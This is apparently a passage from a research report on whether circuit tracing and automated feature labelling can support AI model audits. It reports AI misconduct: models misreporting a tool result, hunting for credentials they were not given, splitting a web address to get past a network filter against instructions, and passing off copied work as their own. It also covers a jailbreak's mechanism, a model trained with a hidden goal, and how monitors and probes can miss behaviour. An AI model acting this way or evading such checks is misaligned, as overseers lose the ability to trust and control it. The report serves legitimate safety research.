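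To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the similarity *a* of their input attributions and the similarity *c* of their output contributions, replaces negative values with zero and combines the two:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

The combined similarity is high only if both values are high. If *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1, it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This helps separate neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer. ADAG averages the similarity over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then uses a clustering algorithm to group the neurons. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

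A language model writes several candidate descriptions of each group. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the group's profile, and ADAG keeps the description with the most accurate predictions. For the eight groups in the Dallas circuit, the researchers also asked a human expert for descriptions and scored them the same way. A score of 1 means the predictions correlate perfectly with the actual profile. On inputs, the expert averaged 0.78 and the language model 0.77. On outputs, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The comparison gave the language model an advantage, because it had 20 attempts at each description and only the best-scoring one was kept.

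ADAG then analysed a set of capital prompts from start to finish, using 64 groups. On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group for the first token of capital cities made the model answer "Texas". Both effects fit the labels, but most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

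### Labels that pointed the wrong way

The most useful test of ADAG is on a jailbreak whose mechanism nobody had published. A user who is in a hurry and has five pills left complains about "ridiculous" advice, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced over 150 variants of the prompt, divided the neurons into 20 groups and changed one group at a time while running the original prompt. They generated 50 replies for each change and had a language model judge which ones gave harmful advice. Without any change, 28% of replies gave harmful advice.

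| Automatic label of the group | Harmful replies with the group switched off | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are a success. The first contains only 13 neurons and is active on the word "pills". Without it, the model gave harmful advice in most replies. The word "ridiculous" triggers the second group, and doubling that group made harmful advice much more common. A developer would learn from these results which parts of the prompt make the jailbreak work and which neurons are involved.

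The other labels are less reliable. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the share of harmful replies, the opposite of what the labels suggest. Arora and colleagues think the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" is responsible for following instructions in general. The interventions showed that all three labels were misleading, but an auditor who read only the diagram would have had no reason to doubt them.

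Interventions can also mislead, because switching off neurons may damage the model more broadly. With the first group of neurons switched off, 21% of the replies were incoherent, compared with 5% when the researchers changed nothing.

### Testing features on specially written prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, labels features by observing them on new prompts. (Their 2026 paper is a revision of the 2025 one on the same method.) A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes a few probes, usually four or five, that vary the content but keep a similar structure. The software records where each feature is active on the probes, and fixed rules then assign the feature to one of four roles:

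- It detects a specific word, such as "Texas".
- It detects a family of related words.
- It represents a relationship and is active across much of the prompt.
- It promotes a word that is about to appear.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Because the rules are fixed, an analyst can check why each feature is in its group.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B's Dallas graph shows why the probes help. On the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the rules label it "Say (capital)". On the original prompt, it is active on the last word, "is", and an analyst who saw only that prompt might think the feature detects that word.

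Birardi and Paulo used a public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. On the Dallas prompt, their method automatically grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The hand-made version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. When only grouped features count as explained, the automatic version scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made one. The automatic version explains more of the output mainly because it includes many more features. The hand-made version reached most of the same completeness with about a twentieth as many features, which makes it easier to read.

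The researchers then tested whether the supernodes could change the model's answer. For prompts about each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The automatic supernodes changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 states, the human-made ones for 38 and randomly chosen features for none. About 100 of the most influential features, chosen regardless of their labels, changed it for only 6.

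This is stronger evidence than a match between descriptions, because the result depends on what the features do in the original model. But it doesn't quite compare a human with a machine, because a hand-made graph existed only for Dallas. Even the "human" version used automatic supernodes for the state that the researchers were suppressing.

The method redirected the answer 72.8% of the time across all pairs of US states, about 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names. It beat both kinds of control in all four areas. But a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, and when the default strength failed, the software searched for one that succeeded. The percentages therefore measure how often the researchers could find a way to redirect the answer, and predictions made in advance would succeed less often.

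Probe prompting also depends on prompts that are easy to vary. It is simple to replace Dallas with another city, but much harder to write four or five close variants of a long conversation that ends in an unexpected refusal.

### What is left for the analyst

All three methods take over labelling and grouping, and they do less to replace the steps before and after.

| Step | Patel and colleagues | ADAG, by Arora and colleagues | Probe prompting, by Birardi and Paulo |
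|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the prompt and token | Human, or filtering rules in the Wikipedia search | Human | Human |
| Label | Language model | Language model | Fixed rules, using probes from a language model |
| Group | Language model | Clustering, with the number of groups set by a human | Fixed rules |
| Trace paths | Human | Software connects the groups and a human reads the result | Software connects the groups and a human reads the result |
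| Form a hypothesis | Human, with a language model to flag promising graphs | Human | Human |
| Test it | Human designs the test | Software changes each group and a human interprets the effects | Software runs swaps that a human designed |

Patel and colleagues' pipeline automates work that they estimate takes one to two hours, but they did not measure how much time it saves an analyst in practice. An analyst can start tracing paths at once if they trust the groups, but may save very little time if they have to reread the passages behind every label. The results for addition and the pill prompt suggest that an auditor would have to do at least some of that checking.

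The tests also rely on knowing what to look for. In the capital prompts, the researchers knew that the missing step was a state or a country. For probe prompting, they specified the input, the intermediate step and the answer for each topic. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may not have this information.

### Whether agreement with human labels shows that an explanation is right

A language model can design experiments as well as read their results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that does both for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, which are much larger than the features in an attribution graph. A researcher gives the agent a task, 20 example prompts and a previously identified circuit. For each component, the agent proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses experiments, reads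 the results and revises its hypotheses until it settles on a description. It can write its own prompts and run interventions. Claude then groups the components by their descriptions.

The agent therefore covers more of the process than the three grouping methods, though it still starts from a finished circuit. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with those in six published studies and used GPT-5 to judge which ones matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude answered in one step from a fixed set of experimental results. Choosing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage on this measure.

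Haklay and colleagues then found that some of the published descriptions used in the comparison were doubtful. One study had described an attention head in a small model, Pythia-160M, as reading from the previous token. On 150 new texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

An agent can also match the experts' answers without analysing anything. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorized the published findings on at least one of the six tasks, and it could guess the answer to others from superficial clues. Comparing final answers doesn't distinguish a correct guess from a conclusion supported by the experiments.

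The same problems affect the grouping methods. The Dallas circuit has been public since March 2025, so a recent language model's training data may include descriptions of it. Patel and colleagues also give their model the prompt and the most likely answers, from which it could infer the intermediate step even if the paper was not in its training data. The interventions reduce this concern, because a lucky guess of "Texas" would not by itself make a group of unrelated features change the answer.

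Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human labels. It checks whether components can replace each other in the model, as components with the same function should. They present this as a first step that doesn't solve every problem they found. Researchers could also plant a mechanism in a model, as they did with the hidden goal, and give the model's graphs to a labelling system that has no description of the mechanism. If the system found the mechanism, it could not have done so by using a memorised published paper.

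## Whether the method could cover enough behaviour for a model audit

An auditor could use circuit tracing to explain a past incident, to search a model for unknown flaws, or to certify that a specific flaw is absent. These purposes require explaining very different amounts of the model's behaviour.

| Purpose | Prompts to trace | Result the auditor needs | Effect of an unreadable graph |
|---|---|---|---|
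| Explain a known incident | The prompt where it happened, and close variants | One explanation that survives testing | The auditor tries a variant or another tool |
| Search for an unknown flaw | Any prompts likely to expose one | One confirmed flaw | The auditor loses one chance among many |
| Certify that a flaw is absent | A random sample of the model's real use | No sign of the flaw in a large sample | The evidence has a gap |

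Only certification requires the method to cover enough behaviour for a model audit. The published demonstrations all concern incidents researchers already knew about or flaws they had some reason to expect.

### Explaining a known incident

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used an attribution graph to explain why the model had misreported a tool's result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the case. Automated tests had shown that when a tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes reported the result it expected instead. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was deceiving the user on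 purpose.

In the graph, two mechanisms competed to determine the answer. One used the tool's result, through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, through a feature for numbers ending in 91, used an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, and this had the stronger effect. Anthropic concluded that the model had repeated its earlier answer and had not set out to deceive anyone.

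Other tools complicated this conclusion. Features for deception became active after the model had written "491". The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model fine-tuned to describe internal activity in words, and its description of the next token mentioned a deceptive response. When they had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets these results to mean that the model gave the wrong report for an innocent reason and then registered that it was misleading.

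This incident suited the method well because the researchers knew which token to trace and had two rival explanations. The list of active features alone would have favoured deliberate deception. However, Anthropic does not report an intervention to test the graph, and an incomplete graph cannot rule out a further influence on the answer. The explanation also depends on which earlier text the model read from, which the original graphs do not establish. For Opus 4.6, the researchers used a different dictionary, a weakly causal crosscoder, and followed the later work on attention by Kamath and colleagues.

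Getting a readable graph for about a quarter of prompts is less of a problem when investigating an incident, because an auditor can often reproduce the incident on several prompts. If each prompt had an independent 25% chance of giving a readable graph, the chance of getting at least one would be 68% with four prompts (1 − 0.75⁴) and 94% with ten. The real chances are probably lower, because similar prompts tend to fail for similar reasons.

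Some incidents can be investigated without an attribution graph. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, it refused to help a user make test prompts more realistic so that a model could not detect that it was being tested. Anthropic found that features for harmful and deceptive requests were already active on the user's text, which suggests that the model misclassified the request as harmful.

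The researchers had also worried that the model was hiding its real reason when it said the work would undermine safety tests. They found no additional features for concealment or false excuses where the model gave this reason. This is weaker evidence, because their sparse autoencoder was trained on a single middle layer and could easily lack the relevant feature.

### Searching a model with a hidden goal

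The closest published evidence on searching for an unknown flaw comes from the model that Marks and colleagues trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from automated scoring systems. Its training data included documents about a fictional study that listed the supposed quirks of these systems. Further training rewarded the model for catering to some of these quirks and penalized it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its goal when asked. The model also began to cater to quirks that this training had not rewarded, including the one about poems.

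In the dictionary for this model, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the quirks. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the fictional study. They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, each once as a user's message to an assistant and once as plain text. The feature was active on all 100 user messages and on one of the plain versions, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the quirks. Five other features that seemed related were active on 19% to 100% of the user messages and on at most 3% of the plain versions.

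This is encouraging for auditors, because the goal was detectable even in conversations that gave the model no chance to act on it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest auditing a model's most deeply ingrained characteristics by listing the features that are active whenever the model plays the assistant, then reading the other passages that activate them. This requires a dictionary of features but no attribution graphs, and a small sample of dialogues would be enough to find a feature that is active in all of them.

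The researchers used graphs to find out how these features affected the model's replies. In the graph for the unrequested verse, the quirk features and poetry features together promoted adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the quirk features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

They found a similar mechanism when a user asked for the top law schools. The model listed five and then changed the subject. In 50 sampled continuations, 42% told the user to call 911 after witnessing a crime, and 56% encouraged the user to vote. Both additions cater to supposed quirks. Suppressing the quirk features reduced the shares to 6% and 0%.

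A third graph traced the model's answer when it was asked for the best ingredient for a soup and said "Chocolate". Training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes. In the graph, the quirk features had only a weak effect, and most of the support for "Chocolate" came from features for ordinary cooking topics such as herbs. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model had learned both the general goal and a separate habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the quirk features still changed this answer to "vegetables", but if a developer removed the goal, the habit might persist in other recipes.

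These experiments were easier than a real search in two ways. The researchers knew the goal in advance and chose replies that displayed it. The model's training data also contained documents describing the goal, and the researchers trained their dictionary on data that included those documents. A goal that a model developed without training on descriptions of it might not have such a recognizable feature.

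The unfaithful-reasoning case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the user's suggested answer to a cosine question, was also easier to investigate than a real audit would be. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and say they had "a clear guess" about the result, so the experiment does not simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to expect. The method also did not trace the causes of attention patterns, so the graph could not show why the model used the user's suggestion at all, which an auditor who suspected a model of flattering its users would particularly want to know.

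### How many prompts certification would take

To certify that a flaw is absent, an auditor has to examine enough prompts that the flaw would probably have appeared. Suppose a flaw operates on a share *p* of all prompts. If the auditor explains *n* prompts chosen at random, the probability that none of them involves the flaw is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out the flaw at 95% confidence means making this probability 5% or less:

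(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a flaw that operates on 1 prompt in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 explained prompts without a finding. If a quarter of attempts produce an explanation, that takes 12,000 attempts. At two hours each, the work takes 24,000 hours, or 12 person-years of 2,000 hours, and explains only one token per prompt. The table gives the same illustrative calculation for other rates. The last column uses the higher of Patel and colleagues' two costs for automated annotation, $0.60 a graph.

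| Flaw operates on | Explained prompts | Attempts | Person-years | Automated annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 | 300 | 1,200 | 1.2 | $720 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 12 | $7,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 120 | $72,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 12 million | 12,000 | $7.2 million |

Rare flaws matter because popular models answer so many prompts. If a model answered 10 million prompts a day, a flaw that affected 1 in 10,000 replies would appear in 1,000 replies a day.

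The two-hour figure is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. They do not say how long an analyst spends on a graph that proves unreadable. If analysts could recognize each of the 9,000 failures in ten minutes, the total for a flaw that appears on 1 prompt in 1,000 would drop to 7,500 hours, a little under four person-years.

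An auditor doesn't need graphs to find a flaw that is visible in the output. Running the model on 3,000 random prompts and reading the replies would support the same statistical claim with much less work. Graphs are worth the extra work only for flaws that can't be seen in the replies, such as a goal that influences the model's advice without appearing in it.

### Why the calculation is too optimistic

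The calculation assumes that the explained prompts are a random sample of all the prompts the auditor tried. They almost certainly aren't, because graphs are more likely to fail on disguised requests, long prompts and cases where a model should have refused but didn't. Dangerous behaviour is also likely in these cases. People who want harmful help often disguise their requests, and a model working as an agent may act on thousands of words of instructions and tool results.

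A more realistic formula separates the yield on prompts where the flaw operates, *y*, from the overall yield. It also includes the probability *s* that an analyst who has a readable graph notices the flaw:

attempts needed ≈ 3 / (p × y × s)

The figure of 12,000 attempts assumes that *y* is 25% and *s* is 100%. If only 5% of the prompts involving the flaw gave a readable graph, the auditor would need 60,000 attempts, or 60 person-years. An auditor who stopped at 12,000 would expect to see 12,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.6 examples of the flaw, and would report 95% confidence despite having a 55% chance of seeing none.

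The auditor can't correct for this by measuring the overall yield, because if the flaw is rare, an overall yield of 25% is compatible with any value of *y*, including zero. Without an assumption about the 9,000 unexplained prompts, the auditor can't even rule out a flaw that operates on three-quarters of all prompts.

The value of *s* is also likely to be well below 100%. A transcoder can fail to capture the step that matters, and an analyst can give a feature the wrong label. If analysts noticed the flaw in half of the readable graphs, they would need twice as many attempts.

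An auditor who traces one randomly chosen token per reply could also easily miss a flaw that affects only one decision in a 500-token reply. A rule for choosing the token, such as tracing the one where the model commits to an action, would help, but a reply may contain several such tokens. A trait like the hidden goal, whose features are active in every dialogue, would be much easier to find.

Lindsey and colleagues themselves caution against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits. They see a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. They think that finding no problems would add only very modest support to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

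An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method misses such flaws 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%

If circuit tracing missed them only 5% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody has measured its miss rate, so an auditor doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

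### What automation could contribute

Automated annotation could make large samples affordable. At $0.60 a graph, labelling and grouping the features in 12,000 graphs would cost about $7,200. Patel and colleagues had a language model filter 1,000 graphs down to ten for people to read. At that rate, people would read 120 of the 12,000 graphs. This would take 240 hours at two hours a graph, compared with 24,000 hours to read them all.

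If automated annotation is cheap enough, an auditor can also make up for a low detection rate by processing more graphs. If a system detected a flaw in only one of every ten readable graphs where it was present, the auditor could in principle process ten times as many. That would require $72,000 for annotation and about 2,400 hours of reading, which is still a tenth of the labour in the original calculation. Even an unreliable system could be worth using to search for flaws, because the auditor can test whatever it finds.

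Certification is more demanding, because the auditor has to know the detection rate. If the system never detects a certain kind of flaw, processing more graphs won't reveal it. The auditor could measure the rate by training copies of the model with known flaws and counting how many the system finds, but the result would apply only to similar flaws.

The cost estimates also depend on conditions an audit might not meet. Patel and colleagues used a small model and describe their search as a proof of concept. Their price of $0.60 covers the language model that annotates the graph, but not computing the graph or training the transcoder. The price also rises with the number of features, so long prompts on a large model would probably cost more.

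### Cheaper tools that cover more text

Developers already use simpler tools to monitor a model's internal activity on a large scale. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied attribution graphs only to some transcripts of interest and used its other tools on far more text.

| Tool | What it shows | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Steps that led to one token | Selected transcripts, Opus 4.6 |
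| Sparse autoencoder features | Concepts active at each token | Samples of training transcripts, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Probes | How strongly a chosen concept is present | Every transcript during most of post-training, Mythos 5 |
| Natural language autoencoder | A written description of the activity at one token | Transcripts that other checks had flagged, and random tokens from coding tasks, Mythos 5 |

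For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic investigated signs of deception by omission with feature monitoring and persona sampling, in which the model writes text as someone other than the assistant. Feature monitoring can find rare events that would take a lot of work to find with graphs. Anthropic reports that on Opus 4.6, one class of features related to being tested was active for genuine reasons on about 1 in 1,000 training transcripts. If a quarter of attempts succeeded, an auditor using graphs alone would need 4,000 attempts on average to explain the first such transcript, or about 8,000 hours at two hours per attempt.

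For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic monitored training transcripts in five steps:

1. Researchers chose concepts to look for, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and software identified the matching features.
2. The software recorded each feature's highest activity on a sample of transcripts.
3. It flagged transcripts on which that activity was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
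4. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the pipeline removed those with an innocent explanation, such as a story about deception.
5. People read the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria it would be scored on. The researchers did not need an attribution graph to find this, and they could see what the model was doing from its commands.

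Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described much wider monitoring with probes, simple detectors trained to recognize a chosen concept in the model's internal activity. Another Claude model then investigated the flagged transcripts, mainly with a natural language autoencoder. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split a web address into fragments to get past a filter. The autoencoder's descriptions of those fragments mentioned a trick to bypass the filter.

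Anthropic warns that natural language autoencoders can hallucinate, and that their descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. To measure how often Mythos 5 represented being graded, the researchers ran the autoencoder on 50 random tokens from each transcript and checked the results against probes. An audit based on graphs would also need a stated sampling rule and a second source of evidence.

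Probes and feature monitors also depend on someone choosing the right concepts. Partly by luck, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had copied from a reference solution and presented the result as ordinary engineering.

### Tracing the transcripts that other tools flag

The argument for using circuit tracing in an audit is strongest when it is applied to a few transcripts that less labour-intensive tools have already flagged. If monitoring found 20 serious cases, tracing one token in each would take about 40 hours and might explain five of them. The auditor would know which behaviour to investigate and could choose the token accordingly. Failed graphs would leave some cases unexplained, but the auditor would still have the evidence from the other tools.

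Attribution graphs could be important to an audit because knowing that a feature is active doesn't tell an auditor how it affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic studied a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Suppressing the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, but by making the model refuse. The same feature could therefore encourage the behaviour by making the model consider the risky option, or discourage it by marking that option as wrong. An attribution graph could suggest which effect dominated in a particular case, and an intervention could test that suggestion.

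However, Anthropic did not need attribution graphs for this experiment and does not list them among its recurring methods for examining Mythos Preview's internals. In some cases, the researchers used a simpler calculation of how strongly individual features affected an output. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that simpler tools may be enough once a researcher has a hypothesis, and that forming one will often be the hardest step. By that reasoning, graphs are most useful for flagged transcripts that nobody can explain.

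Behaviour is sometimes easier to explain from the training data than from the model's internals. Anthropic found that some undesirable behaviours became more common during Mythos Preview's later training, but had difficulty linking the increase to particular internal representations. In some cases, it could trace the behaviour to specific training data by searching for key phrases or commands. An auditor with access to the training data could do the same without a feature dictionary.

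### What outside auditors have time and access to do

Outside testers have had far less time than certifying a model by circuit tracing would take. Anthropic says the UK government's AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. In that time, one analyst working eight hours a day could read 12 graphs and might explain three. If those three came from random prompts and showed no flaw, the analyst could rule out, with 95% confidence, only flaws that are active on more than 63% of prompts.

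The institute instead tested the model's behaviour in simulated situations, where it found no sabotage. It acknowledged that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident it would not be caught. It also found that when asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80% of the time.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for signs of misalignment, received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It found no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, because it thought useful evidence would require substantial, time-consuming further experiments.

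When a model can recognize tests, its good behaviour in them is less informative, which strengthens the case for examining its internal mechanisms. But graphs of test prompts would have a similar weakness, because the model might use different mechanisms in real use. Outside auditors would therefore need a random sample of real conversations to certify that a flaw is absent, as well as access to the model's internals and a dictionary that fits its final version.
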